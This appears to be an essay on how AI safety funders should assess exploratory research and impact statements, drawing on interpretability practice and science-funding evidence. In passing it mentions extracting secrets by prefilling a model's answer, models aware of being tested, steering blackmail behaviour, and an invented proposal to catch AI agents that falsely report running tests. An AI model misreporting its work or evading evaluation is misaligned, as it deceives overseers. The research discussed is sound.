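The first of the team's three rules for exploratory projects is to start in one of its "robustly useful settings", where research could help in several ways, and preferably in one that few people have explored. Examples include lies that released models tell without being instructed to, and whether models have goals or beliefs. Toy models, very small language models and models deliberately made to misbehave don't qualify, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't appear anywhere else. The team still thinks projects on these models can be great, but wants a more convincing case for them at the start.

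One commenter thought that deliberately altered models were often the better choice. For example, researchers can sometimes get a secret out of a model by writing the first words of its answer for it. This may work today only because current models don't recognize the trick, so testing it on a model altered to recognize it would be more informative. After some discussion, the commenter agreed that ordinary models are better for free exploration, while altered ones are more useful for testing a specific problem that researchers already expect.

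The second rule is a time limit. Researchers set it before they start, follow their curiosity until it runs out, and stop every few days to ask what the big idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. The team usually aims for two weeks, but the limit can be longer for work such as designing new kinds of network. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that most things a researcher could do are not fruitful, so researchers need something that helps them drop unfruitful work quickly.

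The team gives a strict version of this rule, which allows a single extension, and a loose one. Under the loose version, researchers check in after two weeks and may continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they make a conscious decision to do so. A funder who adopts the rule should specify which version applies, because a slow but promising project could continue under the loose version after the strict one would have required it to stop.

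The third rule is to test the insight objectively. A simple prediction is enough, and the researcher can think of it after having the insight, but the result should mean something to people outside interpretability. The fact that a feature responds to the right examples is weak evidence that it "represents" awareness of being tested. Better evidence would be that steering with a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model blackmails someone.

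A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, which the team supervised, shows the three rules in use. In the team's simplified account, it went like this:

1. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason, so they compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from.
2. They measured, word by word, how differently the two models predicted the next word. The big differences were rare, and came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider.
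3. They let the base model continue from "Wait" and found that it was decent at reconsidering. This suggested that it already had the skill but was bad at knowing when to use it.
4. They tested this by letting the base model write the answers while the reasoning model occasionally told it to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Nobody could have specified the test in the fourth step at the start, because it depends on what the team noticed in the second step. The test also has no obvious connection to catastrophe. The team accepts this because it had already judged the setting important, so the test only had to show that the insight was correct. This approach relies heavily on the choice of setting, which the team admits is fuzzy and subjective.

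Some good projects may have no objective test yet. One commenter on Google DeepMind's essay proposed allowing them if the researchers can explain why a test is hard to find and why the work is worth continuing without one. The commenter considered this a much harder standard to meet, because it relies on reasoning that is easy to get wrong and takes others a lot of work to check.

The team often recommends a middle course, especially to people early in their careers, in which they choose a tentative task, explore for a few days, and then keep or change the task. The team did this with a large set of transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. Its tentative aims were to find strange behaviour and to see whether the model showed awareness of being tested during training. It found some of both, including a transcript in which the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". The team says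 its work was much less productive before it had an aim.

### How Jack Lindsey's team works

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people when Google DeepMind described its methods, had the opposite experience. The team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before that, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

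One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays when it talks to users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to how much the model was acting as the Assistant. Their goal then became to test whether holding the model's activity high in that direction would make it resist jailbreaks better and flatter users less, without losing ability.

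DeepMind's team thinks the project might have made no progress if the researchers had tried to come up with tasks from the start. The strict version of the team's own time limit would probably have ended the project after about four weeks, though the loose version might have let it continue if the researchers had seen enough to justify that.

DeepMind's team gives two reasons why Lindsey's approach works. Lindsey's team is often among the first to study the internals of a new model and has training records that outsiders can't see, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting wherever it looks. It also has very good research taste, the ability to tell which leads are worth following. DeepMind's team considers these good reasons to relax its rules but doesn't expect them to apply to many readers.

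A funder can easily check the first reason, because an applicant either has access to something new or doesn't. Taste is harder to check, because people usually infer it from past successes, and a handful of successes may owe as much to access as to taste. Newcomers have no record, so judging by taste favours established researchers. A small grant with an early check-in is one way to help newcomers build a record.

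### When to give up

An invented example shows why a time limit can help so much. Suppose two weeks of exploration have a 10% chance of finding a lead, and a lead yields 30 units of progress after ten more weeks of work. Each exploration yields 3 units on average, and the policies differ only in how long they take.

| Policy | Average time per exploration | Units per week |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after two weeks unless there is a lead | 3 weeks | 1 |
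| Work for ten more weeks whatever happens | 12 weeks | 0.25 |
| Stop unless something looks like a lead, but be fooled by 30% of the empty explorations | 5.7 weeks | 0.53 |

The first policy takes three weeks on average because only one exploration in ten needs the extra ten weeks. The third shows the value of an objective test, because researchers who are willing to stop still lose almost half their output if they can't tell a real lead from a mistake that looks promising.

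The example also shows when to extend work on a problem. After two weeks without a lead, a researcher can spend the next two on the same problem or a new one. A new problem has a 10% chance of producing a lead, so the old one is worth another two weeks only if its chance is now above 10%. Failing to find a lead usually lowers that chance, but a new idea or a partial result can raise it.

Different numbers can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two weeks of work have a 1% chance of producing a lead and eight weeks have a 40% chance. A researcher who stops after two weeks now averages 0.14 units a week, and one who allows eight weeks averages 1 unit a week. Lu's project may have been like this. Researchers can therefore benefit from asking people who have done similar work how long they usually waited for the first sign of progress before setting a limit of their own.

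Breakthroughs can also reverse that result. Suppose, with the original numbers, that one in a hundred of the explorations that look empty after two weeks would become a breakthrough with ten more weeks of work. For continuing to do as well as stopping, a breakthrough would have to be worth 1,000 units, or about 33 ordinary leads. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it would have to be worth 100,000. Ngo could reasonably say that Newton's mechanics was worth at least that much. But nobody knows the chance or the value of a breakthrough in AI safety, so a time limit depends on guesses about the future, just as a theory of impact does.

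A funder can set short limits for most explorers and give a few people years. Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests how to check on those few without asking for a practical use. It agrees that open-ended exploration is unusually good at producing breakthroughs, but argues that a field also needs feedback. One of its measures is whether a model still shows a behaviour after researchers switch off everything except the part that supposedly explains it. In 2022 a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. By 2025 Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although they had to train special models. For someone on a five-year grant, progress on a measure like this is much better evidence than a promise that the work will be useful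 eventually.

### Which demands survive the objection

Exploratory research can meet nearly all of a disclosure requirement, because an applicant who can't name a use can still name the question, explain the choice of setting, set a date for a check-in and say who might misuse the result. The remaining objection is Ngo's claim that thinking about impact makes people worse at science. The evidence on this is a few conflicting anecdotes. DeepMind's team did better with an aim in mind, while Lu's project might have failed with one. It seems sensible to ask about impact at the start and at each check-in, and otherwise leave researchers alone.

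A threshold should not require every applicant to describe an end use, because that would turn away work like Lu's and reward applicants who invented a use. It can still require a question that matters, a good setting and a date for an objective test. It should also demand more of projects that take more time. Two weeks of one person's time hardly needs a justification, but five years of a team's time needs at least a measure of progress that could show the team is failing.

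Research that fails a threshold for safety funding can still be worthwhile. Bau wants to know what it means to think, and considers the question worth pursuing even without a practical reason to answer it. A funder of basic science can pay for that work without a theory of impact. Researchers need one only if they claim that the work will reduce catastrophic risk.

Ranking projects by their stated routes to impact works worst when a funder compares exploratory projects with focused ones. An exploratory project has no defined steps whose probabilities can be multiplied, so a reviewer must either score it at zero or make up the numbers. The funder would do better to set aside a separate budget for exploration and compare those projects with one another on their questions, their settings, the applicants' access and how soon a first sign of progress should appear. The size of that budget depends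 mostly on whether the funder agrees with Ngo or with Shah about incremental work, and scoring individual proposals won't settle that.

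## What science funders learned from asking for impact in advance

Long before most AI safety funders existed, public science funders were asking researchers to describe the benefits of their work in advance. Their experience offers mostly indirect evidence on Ngo's argument that this demand works against exploratory research, because few people have studied the demand itself. There is better evidence on how reviewers treat new ideas and on what scientists do when a funder gives them time and freedom.

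### Broader impacts in the United States

Since 1997, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has judged proposals on both their intellectual merit, which is what the work would add to its field, and their "broader impacts", which are its benefits to society. Broader impacts can include bringing more people into science, and UC Davis' *NSF Update* advises applicants on programmes that do this. An astronomer can therefore partly meet the criterion through such a programme, without knowing how a discovery would be useful.

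In December 2025 the National Science Board (2025), which governs NSF, published the results of a three-year review. In a survey of NSF staff, 61% said they gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts, 34% weighted the two equally, and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. Almost all (96%) thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% thought so of broader impacts. Richards, in *Merit Review Under Review*, describes an earlier revision that was meant to clear up the same confusion.

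Most staff treat the impact criterion as secondary, and nearly half find it unclear, so it probably hasn't kept much exploratory research from getting funded. The survey can't confirm this, because it covered a little over 200 staff, relied on their reports of their own habits, and didn't look at which proposals were rejected.

The Board wants to keep both criteria, define them better and rename the second "Societal Benefits". It also wants NSF to fund more research that is bold and potentially high-reward. A reviewer assessing a bold proposal with no foreseeable benefit will have to decide which aim matters more. The old names were still in use in March 2026, according to FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026).

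ASTC, an association of science centres and museums, complains that NSF's greatest public benefits, such as its early work on the internet, were often by-products of excellent research. ASTC takes this as a reason to give broader impacts more attention, though Ngo could use it to argue for giving them less.

### Pathways to Impact in the United Kingdom

The UK research councils introduced a more specific requirement in 2009. Applicants wrote two pages, called Pathways to Impact, on how they would work with people outside universities who might use the research. They also wrote a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. AISI's "pathways for impact" criterion for alignment grants is similar.

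UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which now runs the councils, dropped both documents from 1 March 2020. The official reasons don't fit together very well. Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement* reported that an internal memo presented the change as part of a drive to reduce bureaucracy. UKRI also said the documents had been of little benefit in its funding decisions, according to University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*. The government objected that applicants had to "precisely forecast the long-term benefits" of research whose results are often hard to predict. A commentator in Research Professional News' *The Government wants to make applications easier* did not recognise this description of the policy.

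The government's reason is close to Ngo's. But if the documents made little difference to funding decisions, they can't have excluded many unpredictable projects. The commentator also had a point, because an applicant can plan to meet doctors or engineers every few months without forecasting a discovery.

The University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers that UKRI still required applicants to discuss impact in their main case for support, with no extra pages for it. Impact also made up 25% of the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, up from 20% in 2014, according to the University of Bath's *Future of Impact in UKRI applications*. That assessment rewards impact that has already happened, so nobody has to predict it. In January 2022 UKRI began a consultation on the role of impact in proposals.

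Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what the councils funded with and without the statements. A simple before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because the change took effect in the same month that the pandemic closed British universities.

The available evidence is mostly opinion. In *Ending Pathways to Impact statements should signal the start of wider changes*, Fenby-Hulse thought that the plans had given researchers a strong incentive to consider the wider effects of their work, but doubted that they had led to significant impacts that would not have happened otherwise. In Fenby-Hulse's view, the mistake was to start from one piece of research and ask what good might follow. It would be better to start from a desired change and ask what people need to know and do to bring it about. This is backchaining, so Fenby-Hulse's objection is almost the opposite of Ngo's.

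### How reviewers score new ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best experiment on reviewers, run with an American medical school as part of a real grant competition. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers from the school, who scored them without knowing who had written them. This produced 2,130 scores.

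Reviewers rated each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely "impact on disease care, patients, or research". Each score was therefore a prediction of impact, although applicants had not written a separate impact statement.

To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical publications. A proposal counted as novel if it combined known ideas in ways that nobody had published.

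A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored worse. A straight line fitted to the data puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, a large difference on a ten-point scale, though a straight line can't show the initial rise.

The randomisation supports the finding that evaluators score proposals close to their own expertise about a point lower than distant ones, but not the finding that highly novel proposals score lower. Novelty can't be randomly assigned, so Boudreau and colleagues had to compare different proposals. They used 689 scores for which they had enough information about the applicants, and adjusted for factors such as topic, length and the applicant's publications. They thought it very unlikely that some weakness unrelated to novelty explained the lower scores, but they couldn't rule out that highly novel ideas are worse on average,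 because they had no measure of how good the ideas were.

Even if the low scores were right on average, they could lead a funder to miss a very novel idea with a small chance of huge success. Evaluators' scores were no more spread out for novel proposals than for ordinary ones, although one would expect more disagreement about such ideas. A funder therefore could not have identified them by looking for disagreement.

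Later studies of real funders had similar results. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Veugelers and others found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council. It also describes a Swiss study in which scientists with more novel work got lower ratings and were less likely to receive an award. These results make it less likely that the penalty was peculiar to one medical school. But the applicants in these studies may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

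The choice of reviewers may matter. In a field experiment with NASA, 354 evaluators judged 101 solutions to a robotic arm challenge. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports that evaluators with expertise in several fields scored the solutions differently from other evaluators. In the medical competition, however, specialists and outsiders marked down novel proposals by similar amounts. Bringing in outsiders would have raised scores in general but done little to reduce the penalty for novelty.

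### What scientists do with more freedom

In 1980 reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in a grant application. They thought there was almost no chance that new DNA would find its matching sequence in a mammal's genome. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into that project anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize.

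Like the stories about Newton and Galileo, this leaves out everyone who ignored the reviewers and failed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, a study published in final form in 2011, looked for a more general pattern. They compared NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy nonprofit that funds biologists on quite different terms:

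| | HHMI appointment | Standard NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A person | A project with defined deliverables |
| Length | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Freedom to change direction | High | Limited until the next application |
| Response to early failure | Lenient first review, and two years of further funding if HHMI ends the appointment | Renewal is difficult |
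| Feedback | Detailed | Varies widely |

HHMI was lenient in practice, ending 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the rest after the second. A scientist's recent papers made a clear difference only to the second decision.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on funders such as NIH. Dropping people with no good match in the other group left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners.

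By the researchers' preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% of papers by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They used newer keywords and moved further from their earlier topics, which suggests that they were exploring more.

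Selection could explain part of this. HHMI appoints people it expects to do outstanding work, and their output was already rising before their appointment. Some would have done better than their peers whoever funded them. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists beforehand, for example in their important papers and NIH funding. This weighting alone reduced the estimated effects by about a third. They then compared how much each group had changed from its own earlier output, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

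These corrections can't account for information that the HHMI committee had but the data lack. Suppose two scientists have equally good records, but one is about to leave a safe topic for an ambitious one. A committee that reads their plans may well choose the ambitious scientist. The later successes, failures and new topics would then look like effects of the appointment, although the scientist might have changed direction anyway. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The extra failures are evidence against the idea that HHMI simply picks the best scientists, but they would be expected if it picks the scientists most willing to take risks.

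HHMI's generous research budgets may also explain part of its scientists' success, since those scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. Azoulay and colleagues think the terms of the appointment mattered most, but their study can't separate the effects of length, freedom, tolerance of failure and feedback, since every HHMI scientist got all of them.

HHMI held its scientists to account mostly after they had done the work. At renewal, they submitted their five most notable papers and a short plan, and defended their work before a panel of leading researchers. A safety funder could copy this by asking exploratory researchers for a brief plan at the start and a rigorous account of their results later.

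### Whether research without a planned use gets used

Ngo's argument also assumes that research without a planned use often turns out to be useful. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, tested a similar assumption by tracing 365,380 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 to later patents. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31% produced research that a private company's patent later cited. For patents on approved drugs, under 1% of grants led directly to a patent and 5% produced research that one cited. A funder who counted only its grantees' own patents would have missed most of the use.

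Basic research did almost as well as applied research. Patents cited work from 35% of grants that mentioned a disease and 30% of those that didn't. Grants focused on patients did no better than others, and neither did grants that answered a call for work on a specific problem, except for a slight advantage in drug patents. Research without a disease in mind seemed to take longer to contribute to drugs, but it kept contributing for longer.

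This is good evidence against requiring medical researchers to name a disease. It is weaker evidence about research driven purely by curiosity, because all these grants had already satisfied reviewers at a health agency, who tend to want signs that a project will work. A citation in a patent may also reflect a lawyer's caution more than the research's influence on the invention. On the other hand, the study missed research that influenced a patent only through other papers. It also didn't estimate how many patents would have existed without the grants. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues did so separately, using quirks in NIH's funding rules, and found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private-sector patents.

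Two American agencies tried to answer the question in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment. Teams of specialists looked for science and technology that was new since the equipment's predecessors, and traced each advance back to the people who first worked on it. They identified 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work to test it. About 9% of the events were science and the rest were technology. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

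The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of basic research, commissioned a study of where innovations come from. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). All five originated in research with no practical mission. Such research made up about 70% of the events in the study.

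Much of the conflict comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight's teams counted only work done after the Second World War, which left about 15 years for a missile designed in 1960. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that research without a mission was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation. Most of that research would have fallen outside Hindsight's window. Hindsight's figures fit this explanation, because basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more.

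The dates are only part of the explanation, because Hindsight counted only what was new since the previous weapon, while TRACES counted all the earlier work behind an invention. *Where Does Innovation Come From?* (Pirtle and Moore, 2019) also defends Hindsight's shorter window, pointing out that Hindsight's events became rarer towards the early end of the period. One might have expected more events there if a large mass of older work lay just before the window. Counting events also ignores their importance, since the transistor and a minor improvement to a fuse could each be one event.

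Each agency's study also favoured the kind of research that agency funded. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective one. But the Pentagon was hardly neutral, and its study found that Pentagon money had paid for most of the useful advances. Both studies started from successful technology and worked backwards, so neither could show how much undirected research led to no useful technology.

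Hindsight's report warned readers not to conclude that basic science has little value. It also found that some of the important scientific contributions came from people whose colleagues disagreed with their approach, which supports Ngo's view. In the cases the investigators examined, these people had left their group and found new funding. The report recommended keeping several sources of funding for every field.

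### Which findings are about impact statements

| Evidence | What it covers | What it shows about impact statements |
|---|---|---|
| NSF staff survey | A broad impact criterion | Staff often give it less weight and find it unclear |
| End of Pathways to Impact | A required statement | UKRI found it of little use in decisions; its effect on exploratory work is unknown |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Reviewers' predictions of impact | Novel proposals score lower, with no separate statement involved |
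| European and Swiss studies | Novelty and risk | Nothing directly |
| Azoulay and colleagues on HHMI | Longer, freer funding for individuals | Nothing directly, though fixed deliverables are a related demand |
| Li and colleagues | Basic and applied grants | Nothing directly, but basic work often finds a use |
| Hindsight and TRACES | The origins of successful technology | Nothing directly |

The evidence on impact statements themselves is the weakest, and the better studies examine other questions. The most relevant of these is Boudreau and colleagues' study of the medical competition, in which evaluators were predicting impact when they gave the most novel proposals lower scores. A written theory of impact could increase this penalty by making reviewers rely more on such predictions, or reduce it by explaining why an unfamiliar idea matters. The study's results can't distinguish between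 these possibilities because it had no comparison group of evaluators who judged only scientific quality. If applicants exaggerate, their statements may also mislead reviewers, whatever those reviewers think of novelty.

### What carries over to AI safety

The novelty penalty probably carries over to AI safety in some form, since reviewers there also have to judge ideas unlike those they know. Its size may differ, because AI safety is much younger than medicine, has fewer settled ways of working, and is small enough that reviewers often know the applicants.

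The finding about expertise matters when a funder compares proposals from different areas. If interpretability researchers review a proposal on probes and generalists review one from an area with no specialists, the first may score a point lower just because its reviewers can see more of its problems. The funder should correct for this before ranking the two, for instance by having some people review both.

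The HHMI result is harder to apply because its scientists did no better than the comparison group for three years after their appointment, and began to do better only after four or five. If advanced AI arrives in two to five years, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks it may, an appointment made today might bring benefits too late. Experiments on AI models can be much quicker than experiments on mice, so the delay might be shorter, but nobody has measured it. HHMI also chose from a large field in which many people already had long records of success, and even there Azoulay and colleagues were unsure how far its programme could expand.

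NIH can wait for unexpected uses because it makes so many grants. If 5% of projects eventually lead to something as useful as a drug, a funder with ten independent projects has about a 60% chance that none of them will. With 60 projects, roughly the number in the first round of AISI's Alignment Project, that chance falls to about 5%. Small funders would therefore do better to pool their money for exploratory work than to support two or three such projects each. They should keep more than one group of decision-makers, though, so that a researcher whose approach is unpopular with one group can apply to another.

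Citations and patents also don't measure safety. A discovery that many drug companies use has probably done some good, but one that many AI companies use may mainly have made their models more powerful. So HHMI's highly cited papers and NIH's patents can't show that free exploration would lower the risk from AI.

Safety funders could test the effect of impact statements. They could remove the statement from half the copies of each proposal, assign reviewers at random, and see whether including the statement lowers scores more for exploratory proposals than for focused ones. If scores varied as much as in the medical competition, 100 exploratory and 100 focused proposals, with two reviewers for each version, would be enough to measure the difference to within about half a point. That would take 800 reviews, which is too many for a small fund but possible for several funders working together.

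## How to tell a substantive theory of impact from a cosmetic one

Anyone can write a plausible story about how almost any AI project would reduce risk. A faster chip lets safety researchers run more experiments, and a better chatbot teaches the public what AI can do. Such a story is therefore weak evidence by itself that a project is useful. Suppose that half the proposals a funder receives are useful, and that a competent writer can find a plausible story for 90% of the useful ones and 80% of the rest. With these invented figures, reading a plausible story should raise the funder's estimate that a proposal is useful from 50% to only about 53%.

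### What people write when they have to

Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, interviewed academics in the UK and Australia about the impact statements in their grant applications, such as the UK's Pathways to Impact. Some described these statements as "lies", "game-playing" or "bull-dust", according to Social Science Space's *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (2020). The interviews show that some applicants thought the statements were partly made up, but not how many statements were exaggerated or whether reviewers believed them.

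In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering benefits and harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. The median length was 138 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". About 10% of all papers opted out in this way. The share was 25% for theory papers, but the organisers had told theorists they could opt out. Authors used words for good effects somewhat more often than words for bad ones.

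*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. In 64.3% of them, authors mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes only as a field such as healthcare. Only 10.3% indicated when, rarely more precisely than "immediate" or "long-term". The most common type of impact was efficiency, and authors didn't always explain who would benefit if a method ran faster. Some copied the sentence the organisers had suggested for people with nothing to report: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

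The grant applicants embellished, while many NeurIPS authors wrote as little as they could. Most of the 50 researchers surveyed in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) had spent less than two hours on their statements. Incentives probably explain much of the difference, since the applicants were competing for money and NeurIPS had told authors that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement. A safety funder should expect embellishment if it scores theories of impact, and boilerplate if it collects them without using them.

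In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist, on which authors reported whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. By 2024 the question also covered positive impacts, and authors who answered "no" or "not applicable" were supposed to explain why. Under the guidance, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors should point out any direct path to a harmful use, but they needn't mention that a generic way of training neural networks faster could also speed up the training of harmful ones. This keeps the answers short, but it exempts authors from discussing whether their work speeds up AI in general, a major concern in Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet. ICML, another large conference, still had an impact statement in 2026.

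Checklist answers can also be cosmetic. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. In the main track, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question that required a reason, 44.9% of the reasons were blank or very short. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because a few words can be enough. But some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao also describe an earlier study by Magnusson and colleagues, in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted and some authors gave the same answer to every question.

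All these authors were describing the side effects of work they had chosen for other reasons. Safety researchers have usually thought about risk from the start, so their statements are probably better on average. Outsiders would find this hard to check, though, because most grant applications are private.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A number seems harder to embellish than a story, so an applicant may promise to raise scores on a safety benchmark. In 2024 Ren and colleagues investigated what such scores measure:

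1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school maths and medical exam questions, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

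A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe on that measure. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities about as strongly measures little that is separate from them. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
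|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
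| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. It was hard to predict which ones, and the choice of formula could matter as much as the subject. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The correlation was 95.5% for another measure, the Brier score, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A researcher could therefore report progress on calibration by choosing the Brier score and a bigger model.

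Developers have also reported scores as safety results even though those scores correlate with capability. The benchmark BBQ tests for bias with ambiguous questions and includes questions with a clear answer in the text as a contrast. Google DeepMind used the questions with clear answers as a safety measure, although scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

The models in this study are more than two years old, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating such checks as training methods change. Desai and colleagues later found disagreement among safety benchmarks, which also makes it risky to generalise from one to another. An applicant who relies on a new honesty benchmark should therefore measure its correlation with capability, which cannot be inferred from the benchmark's name or from the results for TruthfulQA.

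Safety research can be useful even when its results correlate highly with capability. People will need some way to supervise AI that knows more than they do, even if today's tests of supervision mostly measure capability. Ren and colleagues reply that if a property improves as models get more capable, developers will probably get it anyway, so safety researchers would do better to work on problems that will remain. They add that overall risk can rise while many safety scores improve, because more capable models also know more about weapons.

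Their reply about counterfactual impact depends on timing. If larger models would gain a property only after dangerous ones were already in use, achieving it earlier could matter a great deal. The correlations also compare different models, whereas many safety methods change how people use or train a single model. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a 77.7% correlation with capability, but its creators intended it for experiments on how people can get truthful information from an AI that knows more than they do. If a researcher keeps the model fixed and shows that people now catch more of its mistakes, the improvement can't come from a more capable model. Ren and colleagues doubt that a whole field will keep to this rule, because researchers have abandoned similar ones before, but a funder can still require it for a particular grant.

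### Signs an outsider can check

A sign is useful if it is common among good projects and rare among bad ones. If 60% of useful proposals have it and only 15% of the others do, finding it raises the funder's estimate from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented too, but six signs seem likely to do much better than a plausible story, because an outsider can check them:

| Sign | How to check it | Cosmetic version |
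|---|---|---|
| A named user | Ask the user what they would do with the result | "Developers and policymakers" |
| A dated, observable intermediate result | Look for it on that date | "Progress towards trustworthy AI" |
| A condition for stopping | Ask how likely it is to be met | A failure that could hardly happen |
| Harms weighed | Ask what the researchers changed because of them | A closing sentence about misuse |
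| A comparison with simpler methods | See whether the simpler method had a fair chance | A comparison with something outdated |
| A past change of course after bad results | Compare the earlier and later plans | A change of topic when funding moved |

The fourth sign is especially easy to imitate. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a NeurIPS statement that ends with the warning that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". This warning applies to every paper on reinforcement learning, so readers learn nothing from it about this one. Researchers who have weighed a harm can usually point to something they did about it, such as keeping part of their data private.

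A past change of course is harder to fake than a promised one because it has already happened. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority after detectors built with them performed worse than simpler ones. Newcomers have no such history, so a reviewer shouldn't count its absence against them.

Applicants who know the six signs will mention all of them, so a reviewer who only looks for the words will soon learn very little. A reviewer can find out with one phone call whether a named user has heard of the project. The signs are also not independent evidence, since a careful writer tends to supply all six at once. They show that a researcher has made claims that could turn out wrong, but the reviewer still has to use the six tests described earlier to judge whether those claims are plausible.

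### Two invented statements

Here is a cosmetic statement:

> Deceptive AI could have catastrophic consequences. Our new training method will make language models more truthful, as measured by TruthfulQA, and lay the foundations for trustworthy advanced AI. We will share our findings with developers and policymakers, and will remain mindful of possible misuse.

And a substantive one:

> AI agents sometimes claim to have run tests that they skipped. If an agent did this while checking a dangerous model, the developer might release that model on false evidence. We will build a program that compares an agent's report with the log of its actions. Company A's monitoring team has agreed to try it on 2,000 old sessions. By 30 June we will publish how many false reports it catches while wrongly flagging at most 1 in 200 honest ones. We will compare it with asking another model whether the report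 matches the log, and will stop if our program's catch rate isn't at least 10 percentage points higher. A developer could accidentally train agents to write false reports that pass our checks, so we will keep some test cases private. Last year we dropped a version that read the agent's internal activity, because it did no better than the version that reads the log.

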